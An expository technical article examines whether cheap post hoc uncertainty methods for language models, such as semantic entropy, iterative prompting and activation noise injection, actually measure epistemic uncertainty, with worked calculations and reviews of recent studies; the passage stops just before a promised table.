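# Do cheap post hoc uncertainty methods for language models measure epistemic uncertainty?

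## What is epistemic uncertainty, and what would measuring it require?

Uncertainty quantification is the branch of machine learning that estimates how far people can rely on a model's predictions. A large language model learns from a very large body of text to assign probabilities to possible continuations of a passage, and so to possible answers to a question. Uncertainty methods for these models usually give each answer a score, and a high score means the answer may be wrong. Post hoc methods do this after the model has been trained. The ones that need the least computation are training-free, meaning that they neither update the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) nor train another network. Papers on these methods often describe the score as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty that comes from gaps in what the model has learned.

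Suppose a model gives each answer a probability of 0.5 when asked whether a fair coin will land heads or tails, and does the same when asked whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". This pair of questions comes from *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019). The probabilities are the same, but a dictionary would settle the Swahili question (the word means "head"). *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey that applies the coin example to language models, points out that no further context or training data would allow a better prediction than 50% for the coin.

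Uncertainty about *kichwa* is epistemic, meaning that it comes from missing knowledge and that more data or a better model could reduce it. Uncertainty about the coin is aleatoric, or "relating to chance", and remains however much the model learns. For language models, aleatoric uncertainty also includes uncertainty over which of several valid answers to give. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) contrast two medical questions in *The Illusion of Certainty*. The question of which hormone a person with type 1 diabetes lacks has one answer, insulin. The question of which medication to take for type 2 diabetes has several plausible answers, including metformin and a sulfonylurea, and some are more likely than others. A model that spreads its probability over those drugs may have little or no epistemic uncertainty.

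Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends on what information is considered available. Someone who knew the full physical state of a coin in the air could predict the result better than chance, so uncertainty that had seemed aleatoric would turn out to be epistemic. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) concludes from this example that the distinction is unambiguous only within a chosen model of the situation. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, likewise treat the split as a modelling convention. The distinction is still useful once the question and the available information are fixed, because it matters whether learning more would help, especially when a system can decline to answer or look something up.

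### Many models that fit the same data

Bayesian statistics offers the standard way to quantify ignorance. Training normally produces one set of weights, but other sets would have fit the training data about as well and would answer some questions differently. A Bayesian starts with a prior distribution over weights and updates it on the training data by Bayes' rule. The result is the posterior, which gives the plausibility of each set of weights given the data. The Bayesian then predicts by averaging the predictions of all these models, weighted by plausibility. With unlimited data, the posterior concentrates on a single set of weights and, as Gillis and Trappenberg put it, epistemic uncertainty vanishes. Nobody can compute the exact posterior except for the simplest networks, so practitioners approximate it, for instance by training several networks from different random starts and treating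 them as draws from the posterior.

The next ingredient is predictive entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution over answers is:

H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

The sum runs over the possible answers y. Natural logarithms give entropy in nats. Entropy is 0 when one answer has all the probability, and log 2 ≈ 0.693 when two answers each have probability 1/2. For language models, it makes sense to count "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" as one answer, since they mean the same thing.

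Write θ for a set of weights drawn from the posterior and p_θ for the prediction it produces. The entropy of the averaged prediction then splits exactly into two parts:

H(average of p_θ) = average of H(p_θ) + I(y; θ)

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right, the expected entropy, is the average uncertainty of the plausible models, each taken alone, and is usually interpreted as aleatoric. The last term, the mutual information between the answer and the weights, is the part of the total that comes from disagreement among the models, and is usually interpreted as epistemic. Critics dispute that these two terms isolate chance and ignorance.

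Two equally plausible models and a question with two answers are enough to see the formula at work. All entropies below are in nats.

| Model 1 | Model 2 | Averaged prediction | Total | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.9 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

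The averaged prediction and the total uncertainty are the same in every row. In the top row, both models give the two outcomes equal probability, as they should for a coin. In the bottom row, each model predicts a different answer with certainty, which could happen if the training data contained too little Swahili to settle the meaning of *kichwa*. The averaged prediction alone can't distinguish these cases.

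*Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models* (2023) describes the epistemic term, mutual information, as the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence of the plausible models from their average. This divergence, KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log(q(y)/p(y)), is the extra loss from predicting p when the answers follow q, and it is 0 only when the two distributions match. In the bottom row of the table, each model's divergence from the average is log 2, so the expected divergence is again 0.693.

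### Why one frozen model scores zero

A deployed language model is usually frozen, meaning it has one fixed set of weights, so the posterior in the formula has a single member. The averaged prediction is then that member's prediction, the expected entropy is the entropy of the same prediction, and the difference is H(p) − H(p) = 0. This holds for every question and every frozen model. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that the formula then assigns all the uncertainty to the aleatoric term, even when it comes from missing knowledge. The model's 0.5/0.5 predictions on *kichwa* and on the coin both come out as 0.693 nats of aleatoric uncertainty and zero epistemic uncertainty.

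Drawing more answers from the model does not change this, because they all come from the same p. A thousand samples only give a more precise estimate of the entropy of p. Every training-free method that aims at mutual information must therefore get variation from another source, such as random noise added to the model's activations (the numbers that each layer computes for a given input), variances taken from a dataset of other inputs, or random perturbations of the last layer. Each of these produces several predictions instead of one, and the formula then gives a positive number. That number reflects ignorance only if the variation represents models that the training data leave plausible. It is easy to add noise, but hard to find a reason to think that the noise resembles a posterior over such models.

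The zero result is about uncertainty over weights, but epistemic uncertainty can also be defined without reference to weights. *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (2025) considers a model that predicts how a person or other source will answer a series of questions. It treats epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty about answers not yet observed, which would disappear if one could observe an unlimited number of them. Under this definition, a frozen model can, at least in principle, distinguish the randomness of a coin toss from its own ignorance of a word. Its forecast for a coin it takes to be fair should stay at 0.5 after it sees one toss, but its answer about *kichwa* should change completely after it sees one reliable translation. The variation still comes from outside the model's first answer, in this case from text added to the prompt. Lin and colleagues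 also cite work in which small probes, trained to read a model's internal states, separated inherently unanswerable questions from ones that a larger model could answer. So a frozen model may well contain information about what it doesn't know, even though this formula doesn't measure it.

### Spread among models, or distance from the truth

So far "epistemic uncertainty" has meant spread: how much the plausible models disagree. A rival definition starts from the truth. Let p* be the true answer distribution, the probabilities with which each valid answer is correct, and let p be the model's prediction. Tomov and colleagues define total uncertainty as the cross-entropy between them, the average loss the prediction incurs when answers follow p*, and it splits like this:

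cross-entropy(p*, p) = H(p*) + KL(p*‖p)

H(p*) is the aleatoric part, which depends only on the question, and the gap KL(p*‖p) is the epistemic part. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (Bakman, Kang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same definition to each token, the word or piece of a word that a language model produces at one step.

For the coin, p* and the prediction are both 0.5/0.5, so the gap is 0. For *kichwa*, p* is 1/0 and the prediction is 0.5/0.5, so the gap is log 2 ≈ 0.693 and the aleatoric part is 0. The gap separates the two questions for a single frozen model, which mutual information could not do. But computing it requires knowing p*. Bakman and colleagues call the true distribution unknown and intractable, and approximate it by imagining the same model under a perfect prompt. Tomov and colleagues estimate it for factual questions by counting how often facts occur together in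 text. The gap can be used to evaluate uncertainty scores, but a system in ordinary use cannot compute it for a question whose answer nobody has yet checked.

The definitions can give opposite results. If the two certain, contradictory models from the bottom row of the table make predictions about the coin, their mutual information is at its maximum, but their averaged prediction of 0.5/0.5 is exactly right, so the gap is 0. Tomov and colleagues prove the general version of this result. If ten models all give 99% to "tail" as the meaning of *kichwa*, they agree completely, so their mutual information is 0, and their predictive entropy is only 0.056 nats. But the gap is −log 0.01, or about 4.6 nats.

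There is nonetheless a close connection, which *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification via Risk Decompositions for Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Kotelevskii and Panov, 2024) derives. The paper starts with the expected loss of a prediction p at one input and subtracts the expected loss of the true distribution p*. With logarithmic loss, the difference is KL(p*‖p). Since p* is unknown, the paper substitutes models drawn from the posterior. Averaging each model's divergence from the averaged prediction gives mutual information. Substituting the averaged prediction for p* as well gives the divergence of a distribution from itself, which is 0. A calculation that can use only the model's own prediction as the truth therefore always gives 0, the same result found earlier for the frozen model.

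Mutual information is therefore best seen as an estimate of the gap, made from the model's own beliefs, and it can be no better than the posterior used to compute it. It can go wrong when no available setting of the weights matches the truth. As data accumulate, the plausible models then converge on the closest available approximation, so their disagreement shrinks to zero while part of the gap remains. *DEUP* (2021) warns about disagreement-based measures for this reason and argues that excess loss is the sounder measure of epistemic uncertainty. Even without this mismatch, the estimate can be poor when data are limited. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) treats mutual information as an estimator of how much predictive entropy would fall with unlimited new data. In its tests on very simple models with exactly computed posteriors, the estimate could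 still be far off when there was little data.

Epistemic uncertainty has other proposed definitions besides spread and gap. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in a position paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, tabulate seven schools of thought on the two kinds of uncertainty and show how they conflict in a case much like the bottom row of the table. In their case, a learner has narrowed the possibilities to two models, one giving an outcome probability 0 and the other probability 1. The learner's epistemic uncertainty is maximal if defined as disagreement between the models, but close to minimal if defined by the number of models still possible, because only two are left. A third definition uses the input's distance from the training data, and can't be applied without knowing what those data were. Anyone who reports "epistemic uncertainty" without defining it leaves unclear which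 of these quantities they mean.

### How studies grade a score

Because p* is rarely available, most studies of language models test an uncertainty score indirectly. They collect questions with known answers, mark each of the model's answers right or wrong, and check whether the wrong ones have higher scores. The usual summary is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. Suppose three wrong answers have scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and two right answers have scores of 0.5 and 0.1. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

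AUROC measures only how well a score ranks positive cases above negative ones. Multiplying every score by ten leaves it unchanged, so it can't show whether 0.7 is a sensible amount of uncertainty. The result also depends on which cases the experimenter counts as positive. In some studies these are unfamiliar inputs instead of wrong answers, and a score that detects one may not detect the other. Lin and colleagues note that longer outputs accumulate more loss and that correctness also varies with length, so a score that merely tracks length may appear to predict errors.

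The biggest limitation is that a score can do very well on a test without separating epistemic uncertainty from chance. This can happen when every question has exactly one right answer, because H(p*) is then 0 throughout and total uncertainty equals the gap. Tomov and colleagues point out that researchers have evaluated most methods for language models in almost exactly these conditions.

### Four tests for the label

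A high AUROC is therefore not enough to show that a method measures epistemic uncertainty. Four more specific tests follow from the definitions above, though the two definitions do not support them equally.

1. The score should fall when the model learns the relevant facts. Both definitions support this. *Excess risk analysis for epistemic uncertainty with application to variational inference* (2022) states the expectation for spread-based measures, which should converge to zero as training data accumulate. The gap shrinks as well, provided the model is able to represent the truth: a model that moves from 0.5 to 0.99 on the correct meaning of *kichwa* cuts its gap from 0.693 to 0.010 nats. The fall need not be steady, since Bickford Smith and colleagues note that a particular batch of new data can leave a model more uncertain than before. Plain predictive entropy also passes on a question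 like this one, so the test removes some candidates without establishing the rest.

2. The score should not rise merely because several answers are valid. The gap supports this directly, because it leaves out H(p*). A model that gives each diabetes drug its proper share has substantial entropy and a gap of 0. Spread supports the test too, since models that all propose the same shares have no mutual information however wide the shares are. Predictive entropy fails by construction. The word "merely" matters, though. A model may know which drugs are candidates and have little idea how likely each one is, and both definitions then rightly give a positive value.

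3. The score should on average be high for confident errors. This test rests on the gap. When one answer is right, the gap equals −log of the probability the model gave to it, which is large whenever the model was sure of something else. Spread supports the test only if the plausible models disagree about the error. If they share it, the spread definition gives zero, and by its own lights zero is correct. A position paper titled *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* makes this its main complaint against current methods: they measure the internal consistency of a model's outputs and miss answers that are stable and wrong.

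The words "on average" are there because even an ideal reasoner is sometimes confidently wrong. If it gives 99% to each of a thousand answers, with probabilities as good as its evidence allows, about ten of those answers will be false, and nothing in the evidence shows which ten. No score computed from the reasoner's beliefs can identify them, so it would be unfair to expect a post hoc method to do so. Lin and colleagues cite a related proof by Kalai and Vempala about calibrated language models, whose stated probabilities match how often they are right. Such a model must still make up some facts, at a rate no lower than the share of facts that appeared only once in its training text. Confident errors should count against a method when they are common and routinely get low uncertainty scores.

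4. The score should reflect what is known about this input, and not how inputs differ from one another. Both definitions support this, because both hold the question fixed. Mutual information varies the weights and asks how the answer to one question changes; the gap compares two distributions over answers to one question. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the practical reason: a patient wants to know how reliable a test result is in her own case, and the average reliability of the test does not tell her. Between-input variability reverses the arrangement by keeping the model fixed and changing the question. Imagine that the correct weights were known exactly, so that no uncertainty about them remained. The activations would still differ from a question about coins to a question about Swahili, and a variance computed across those questions would still be well above zero.

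## What does disagreement among sampled answers show?

The most common training-free methods involve asking a model the same question several times and measuring how much its answers vary. The answers may differ because a language model can draw each token at random according to its probabilities instead of always choosing the most probable one. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar turned this variation into a score called semantic entropy in 2023, and Farquhar, Kossen, Kuhn and Gal developed it further in *Nature* in 2024.

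### From ten answers to one number

The method draws K answers to one question. A second model then compares answers in pairs to check whether each implies the other. If so, the two go into the same group. *HalluScan* (2026) describes the simplest version, in which a group's probability is its share of the K answers and the score is the entropy of those shares.

Suppose ten answers fall into groups of six, three and one. Their semantic entropy is

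−(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) ≈ 0.898 nats

The semantic entropy of ten answers reaches its maximum, log 10 ≈ 2.303, when every answer has a different meaning. It is 0 when all ten have the same meaning, even if they are all wrong. In *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2026) asked Falcon-40B-Instruct which author created the fictional Sergeant Cuff. The model answered Charles Dickens (the right answer is Wilkie Collins) with a semantic entropy of 0. Its semantic entropy was also 0 when it correctly named albedo as the measure of how well a heavenly body reflects light.

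The score can be 0 even when the model gives other answers some probability. If a second answer has a probability of 10%, ten samples will all miss it about 35% of the time. The original version of semantic entropy makes fuller use of the samples by weighting each group by the probabilities that the model gave to its answers, but it then rescales the weights to add up to 1. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues object to the rescaling. In their example, the sampled answers to a question about a coronation march account for 80% of the model's probability in one scenario and 40% in another. The groups have the same relative weights in both scenarios, so semantic entropy is 1.07 nats in both. Their variant, evidential semantic entropy, accounts for the missing probability and gives 1.27 nats in the first scenario and 1.52 in the second.

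They call the missing part epistemic uncertainty, but it is the researcher's uncertainty about which answers the model would give. Drawing more samples would resolve it without teaching the model anything about the march.

### How the variants compare

Other variants use degrees of similarity between answers instead of sorting them into all-or-nothing groups. Graph-based methods weight the link between each pair of answers by how similar their meanings are, then use the links to estimate the number of separate meanings. Kernel language entropy computes an entropy from a matrix of the pairwise similarities. Eigenscore and effective rank compare the model's activations for the sampled answers instead of their text.

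These refinements have made little difference to AUROC. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty*, drew ten answers per question from three models with 7 or 13 billion weights and averaged the results over four datasets. Semantic entropy, its simple counting version, Eigenscore and effective rank all averaged between 0.747 and 0.777, and for any one model the best and worst of the four differed by less than 0.01. Taking account of meaning made a much larger difference, since an entropy computed only from token probabilities scored 0.62 to 0.66.

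In 40 experiments by Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues, covering ten models and four datasets, evidential semantic entropy won significantly more often than each of seven alternatives, including semantic entropy and kernel language entropy. But the differences were small. For Llama-2-7B on TriviaQA, the AUROCs were 0.832 for the evidential version, 0.817 for semantic entropy and 0.815 for the kernel version, each with a margin of error above 0.02. Among models tuned to follow instructions, the lead over the kernel version was not significant. Both comparisons used small or old models and short answers, so the methods could rank differently on current systems.

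### Temperature changes the spread

All the sampled answers come from one set of weights, and sampling adds randomness only after the model has computed its token probabilities. Semantic entropy therefore estimates predictive entropy. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues accordingly say they aim to measure total uncertainty.

The spread also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly sampling favours probable tokens. For one-token answers, sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. The 0.6/0.3/0.1 distribution from the first example changes as follows.

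| Temperature | Probabilities | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78 / 0.20 / 0.02 | 0.594 |
| 1 | 0.60 / 0.30 / 0.10 | 0.898 |
| 2 | 0.47 / 0.33 / 0.19 | 1.038 |

Every row uses the same weights, so the model's epistemic uncertainty is the same in each. As the temperature approaches zero, the samples converge on the model's top answer and their entropy approaches zero, however high the epistemic uncertainty is.

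Temperature can change which of two questions looks more uncertain. Suppose a model splits its probability equally between two answers to question A. On question B, it gives 70% to one answer and 3% to each of ten others. At temperature 1, the entropies are 0.693 for A and 1.302 for B. At 0.5, A stays at 0.693 but B falls to 0.132, because the lower temperature nearly eliminates the ten unlikely answers. A ranking of questions by uncertainty, and the AUROC computed from it, can therefore depend on the temperature the experimenter chose.

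A good reason to sample at temperature 1 is that it leaves the model's computed probabilities unchanged. But studies use various temperatures, often between 0.5 and 1, and some also exclude unlikely tokens, so their entropies are not directly comparable.

### Are these methods just clustering?

In a position paper, Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) describe uncertainty quantification for language models as "just unsupervised clustering". They base their claim that current methods miss stable errors on a comparison with clustering algorithms, which group similar items without being told the right grouping. Semantic entropy clusters answers explicitly, and graph-based methods do so implicitly when they estimate the number of meanings. The paper extends the argument to P(True), which asks the model whether its own answer is true and uses the probability the model assigns to "True".

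Part of the evidence is that the scores depend on settings such as temperature. The paper also compares which questions the methods flag, using the model Qwen2.5-32B and a dataset of science questions. Its overlap figures imply that only about 24% of the questions in the top 10% by semantic entropy were also in the graph-based method's top 10%, and about 15% were in P(True)'s. Chance would give 10%. If these methods all measure the model's ignorance, they should agree much more.

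The low overlap is also a problem for the paper's own thesis, since methods that did essentially the same thing should agree. The evidence that "clustering" describes P(True) is weak. It rests on a plot in which the model's internal states separate into regions of high and low P(True). The model computes P(True) from those states, so we should expect some separation whether or not "clustering" is a good description.

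The word "clustering" also misplaces the fault. Chen and colleagues exempt plain token-level entropy from their description, but it is also low when a model is confidently wrong. Both kinds of method calculate a score from the model's own output, without checking it against anything outside the model. The paper also exempts ensembles, which compare separately trained models, and classifiers trained on answers that people or programs have marked right or wrong.

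A Bayesian could object that a score should reflect what the model believes, even when the belief is false. Chen and colleagues accept the distinction but reply that a score is of little use as a safeguard if it gives high confidence to a false answer. This is a fair point about usefulness, but it doesn't establish what the score measures, and a system's designer may need to know both.

### How often models repeat a wrong answer

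How much the critique matters in practice depends on how often a model makes the same mistake in every sample. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) tested three models on questions that require a calculation from an excerpt of a company's financial filing, and compared each model's main answer with eight further samples. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) used GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult graduate-level science questions with four options each. It analysed samples that 53 participants in a graduate course had drawn from OpenAI models, and included a smaller check on Anthropic's Claude models.

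| Study | Model | Agreement required | Wrong among agreeing answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | Qwen3-8B | 8 of 8 samples | 23% |
| Wang | Gemma-2-9B | 8 of 8 samples | 19% |
| Wang | Llama-3.1-8B | 8 of 8 samples | 15% |
| Ding | GPT-4.1 | at least 80% of 50 samples | 48% |
| Ding | Claude Opus 4.7 | at least 80% of 10 samples | 36% |
| Ding | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | at least 80% of 10 samples | 20% |

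A consistency check misses an error when all the sampled answers agree. In Wang's counts, such errors made up about 62% of all errors for Qwen3-8B, 44% for Gemma-2-9B and 13% for Llama-3.1-8B. Llama was the least accurate of the three, but its answers were unanimous far less often, so a consistency check would catch a larger share of its errors.

When Ding shuffled the GPQA answer options, GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content in only 56% of cases, so some of its agreement came from a bias toward certain positions in the list. A few questions may also have a wrong answer key. The 48% figure therefore probably overstates how often the model holds a stable false belief about the science. Answers with more agreement were still more often right in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark in the main study, though the correlation was weak to moderate (0.20 to 0.59).

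In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) selected the errors that a model repeated in its main answer and in 15 further samples at temperature 0.5. Semantic entropy separated these errors from correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.36 to 0.54, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied between samples. Much of this difference comes from how the errors were selected, because a wrong answer that never varies has an entropy near 0. More worryingly, as models grew from 1 to 72 billion weights, the number of varying errors fell sharply, while the number of repeated errors stayed about level or rose slightly. Repeated errors, which sampling misses, therefore made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

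Popular misconceptions are a likely source of repeated errors. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, whose questions target common false beliefs that a model can learn from people's writing. The average entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, and the AUROC was 0.58.

However, a confident error does not always come from missing knowledge. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) took questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six and changed the surrounding prompt, for example by adding an instruction to be truthful. The model then got 4% to 14% of these questions wrong, and 9% to 43% of those errors came with high certainty. A method that gives one of these confident errors a low uncertainty score has failed to detect an error, but it has not clearly failed to measure ignorance, since the model could give the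 right answer under another prompt.

Sampled answers can also agree when the model doesn't know the answer. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) points out that a model trained to decline unanswerable questions gives low-entropy refusals. Ten replies of "I don't know" have a semantic entropy of 0, the same as ten correct answers.

### When the spread does track errors

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers serious support for sampling. It tested whether models are calibrated, meaning that the share of samples that agree on an answer matches the chance that the answer is right. Using 50 samples per question at temperature 1 on two mathematics and two factual datasets, it found that base models, which have learned only to predict text, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, even those with under a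 billion weights.

Their explanation starts from the training loss. A model that puts 70% of its probability on its top answer but is right only 60% of the time could lower its loss by shifting some probability away from the top answer whenever that answer has 70%. Training should find such an easy improvement, provided that the model can predict from the question alone how its answers will be distributed. The researchers prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no improvement of this kind remains. They assume that training reaches this point, and their experiments support the assumption.

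The defence applies least to the models people mostly use. When base models were trained further to become assistants, methods that reward preferred answers often made them overconfident. Step-by-step reasoning also worsened calibration, because a model often can't predict its final answer before it has done the reasoning. On school-level mathematics, base models that reasoned were underconfident, because their most common answer was almost always right but made up only a modest share of the samples. Wang's financial tests used instruction-tuned models, step-by-step reasoning and a temperature of 0.7. The calibration result covers different conditions, so the many unanimous errors in those tests do not contradict it.

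Even if a model were perfectly calibrated, the spread of its sampled answers would not measure its ignorance, because calibration is a property of averages over many questions. A model that gave its most likely answer to every question a probability of 60% and was right 60% of the time would be calibrated, but its scores could not separate right answers from wrong ones. The link between spread and error also depends on each question having a single right answer.

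### Feeding an answer back

In 2024, Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues proposed a way to get more from a frozen model than the spread of its answers. Their method, iterative prompting, checks whether the model's probabilities move when the prompt contains one of its earlier answers. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025), which adapts the method to computer code, describes the steps. The user samples an answer, appends it to the original question and asks again. After grouping the answers by meaning, the method estimates how often each pair of first and second answers occurs. It then compares these frequencies with what they would be if the two answers were independent:

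I = Σ p(a, b) log( p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) )

Here a is the first answer, b is the second, and the sum runs over all pairs. The result is the mutual information between the two answers, rather than between an answer and the weights, so it can be positive for a single frozen model.

A model might give "head" and "tail" equal probability as the meaning of *kichwa*, then give 90% to whichever answer the new prompt mentions. Each matching pair of answers then has probability 0.45 and each mismatched pair 0.05, so the mutual information is about 0.368 nats. For a fair coin, the forecast should stay at 0.5 whichever outcome the prompt mentions, so all four pairs have probability 0.25 and the mutual information is 0. The same reasoning applies to a question with several valid answers, if the model's probabilities for them are already correct.

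The interpretation assumes that a model changes its answer because it lacks knowledge, but the model may repeat the added answer, which is only its own guess, simply because it tends to copy from its prompt. The *HACK* experiments give some reason for concern, since changing the prompt led models to abandon correct answers that they had given six times in a row. The score also misses confident errors. If the model wrongly answers "tail" whatever the prompt suggests, its second answer does not depend on its first, and the score is 0.

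## Does adding noise to activations sample other plausible models?

Noise injection slightly alters the network before each answer, whereas sampling and iterative prompting leave it unchanged. If the training data also support the altered networks, their disagreement is arguably epistemic uncertainty in the Bayesian sense. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025) make this claim in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection Through Noise Injection* for a method that needs no training and takes hardly any longer than ordinary sampling.

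### One noise vector per answer

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both add their output to a running vector that goes on to the next layer. The algorithm works on the MLPs in roughly the top third of the stack:

1. Draw a vector ε of random numbers, one for each activation, uniformly between 0 and a constant α. This distribution is written U(0, α).
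2. Generate an answer at an ordinary temperature, adding the same ε to the MLP activations of every selected layer at every token.
3. Repeat with a fresh ε until there are ten answers.
4. Compute the entropy of the ten final answers.

In their main case study, Liu and colleagues added noise in layers 20 to 32 of Llama-2-7B-chat, with α = 0.07 and a temperature of 0.5. They used the 1,319 test problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. They counted a question as a hallucination if the most common of the ten answers was wrong.

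### The case for calling it a posterior

Adding a constant to a layer's output has the same effect as changing its bias, a number the layer adds for every input. Each ε therefore defines a slightly different set of weights. Because ε stays fixed for a whole answer, a single altered model generates all of it, whereas temperature sampling draws new randomness at every token. Liu and colleagues treat the collection of altered models as a stand-in for the posterior. These models keep every trained weight except the chosen biases, which lie anywhere between their trained value and that value plus α.

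They defend the narrow range by noting that a posterior concentrates as data accumulate, and language models train on enormous amounts of data. They also argue that noise in the biases acts like noise in the weights. But their derivation gives all the weights feeding a neuron the same random number, and it assumes the neuron's total input is about the same for every question. If each weight had its own noise, the noise reaching the neuron would depend on how large its inputs were for each question.

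The stand-in posterior is also not centred on the trained weights, although the text describes it that way. U(0, α) puts the trained value at the bottom of the range for every perturbed bias. At α = 0.07, the average shift is 0.035, which is larger than the standard deviation of 0.02. Using positive noise is a practical choice, because the activation function in most of these models tends to produce non-negative values.

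In an ablation with Llama-3.2-3B on CSQA, a set of multiple-choice commonsense questions, the AUROC was 0.7072 without noise, 0.7283 with positive noise and 0.7227 with zero-centred noise of the same variance. Zero-centred noise thus kept about three quarters of the gain, so the off-centre range is a flaw in the Bayesian description more than in the detector.

### What small noise measures

Let f be any number that the model computes for a question, such as the log-odds between two answers. If the noise is small, f changes almost linearly:

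f(ε) ≈ f(0) + s·ε

Here s is the sensitivity, a list of slopes that give how fast f changes with each entry of ε. The entries are independent, and a uniform distribution of width α has variance α²/12, so

Var f ≈ (α²/12) ‖s‖²

where ‖s‖² is the sum of the squared slopes. The first factor is the same for every question, so only the sensitivity can make one question score higher than another. At α = 0.07, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 for every neuron and every topic, whether the training data covered that topic a million times or never.

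Liu and colleagues share ε across layers because independent noise would partly cancel when the layers' outputs add up. With Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K, shared noise gave an AUROC of 0.827, independent noise 0.802 and no noise 0.765. But under the formula, sharing also makes the noise stronger, which might explain its higher AUROC. If eight layers had identical slopes, shared noise would produce 64 times the variance of one layer, and independent noise eight times. The comparison used the same α for both, so it doesn't separate the effect of sharing from the effect of strength.

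The linear approximation works well for small noise in a real language model. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) added random noise to all the weights of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and recorded where the most probable token changed. They then recalculated the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into token probabilities, using only the slopes. This calculation reproduced 97.5% of the changes at a quarter of the noise level used in their main experiments, 89.7% at that level, and 25.3% at six times that level.

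Sensitivity can be high without any ignorance. Suppose a model gives heads a probability of 0.51 for a fair coin, so the log-odds are 0.04, and suppose ‖s‖ = 10. If we centre the noise at zero for simplicity, the log-odds vary with a standard deviation of about 0.2. Nearly all the altered models then give heads a probability between 0.41 and 0.61, and the mutual information computed from those probabilities is only about 0.005 nats. But at temperature 0 each altered model outputs only its more probable answer, which makes these small differences look like disagreement. About 42% of the models output "tails", and the entropy of their answers is 0.68 nats, close to the maximum of 0.693.

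By contrast, the noise would almost never change a confident wrong answer. If the model wrongly gives 99% to "tail" as the meaning of *kichwa*, the log-odds are 4.6, more than 20 standard deviations from the point where the answer would change. The sensitivity would have to be about ten times as high for even 1% of the altered models to answer differently.

Liu and colleagues use temperature 0 only to isolate the effect of the noise. Their full method samples ten answers at temperature 0.5, so those answers estimate total uncertainty. Isolating the epistemic part would require subtracting the average entropy of the altered models' answers, but the method draws only one answer from each model and makes no such correction. Even if the noise came from the exact posterior, a question about the outcome of a fair coin flip would still receive a high uncertainty score.

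A related method, *TokUR* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), does make the subtraction. It adds random noise to the attention weights along a small number of directions, computes total uncertainty and expected entropy for each token, and subtracts the second from the first to get mutual information. A constant called the perturbation strength sets the size of the noise. *TokUR* describes its approximate posterior as "input-agnostic". This is not a flaw in itself, because a posterior over weights never depends on the question a user asks next. But it should depend on the training data, and here the data affect only the distribution's centre and directions, not its width.

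### How training data should change the width

Linear regression shows what the width ought to do, because there the exact posterior has a simple formula. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give its covariance as

(XᵀX/σ² + I/λ)⁻¹

where X contains the inputs seen in training, σ² is the variance of the noise in the observations, λ is the prior variance of each weight and I is the identity matrix. If each training example involves only one feature, with value 1, the variance of that feature's weight is 1/(n/σ² + 1/λ) after n examples. With σ² = λ = 1, it is 1 before any examples, 0.1 after nine and 0.01 after 99. A model with 99 examples about coins and none about Swahili would have a hundred times as much variance in its Swahili weight. U(0, α) gives both weights the same variance.

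The best defence of noise injection is that training can change how sensitive the output is to the noise. This can happen in a deep network, though not in a linear model, where the slope of the output with respect to a weight is the input. For a choice between two answers, the slope of a probability p is p(1 − p) times the slope of the log-odds, so it shrinks as the model becomes confident. A noise-based score can therefore fall when the model learns a fact, as the first test for the epistemic label requires. But predictive entropy can too, and both also fall when the model becomes confident of something false.

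Liu and colleagues used validation data to choose α separately for each model and dataset. The table gives each chosen α and the resulting improvement in AUROC over sampling without noise, in units of 0.01.

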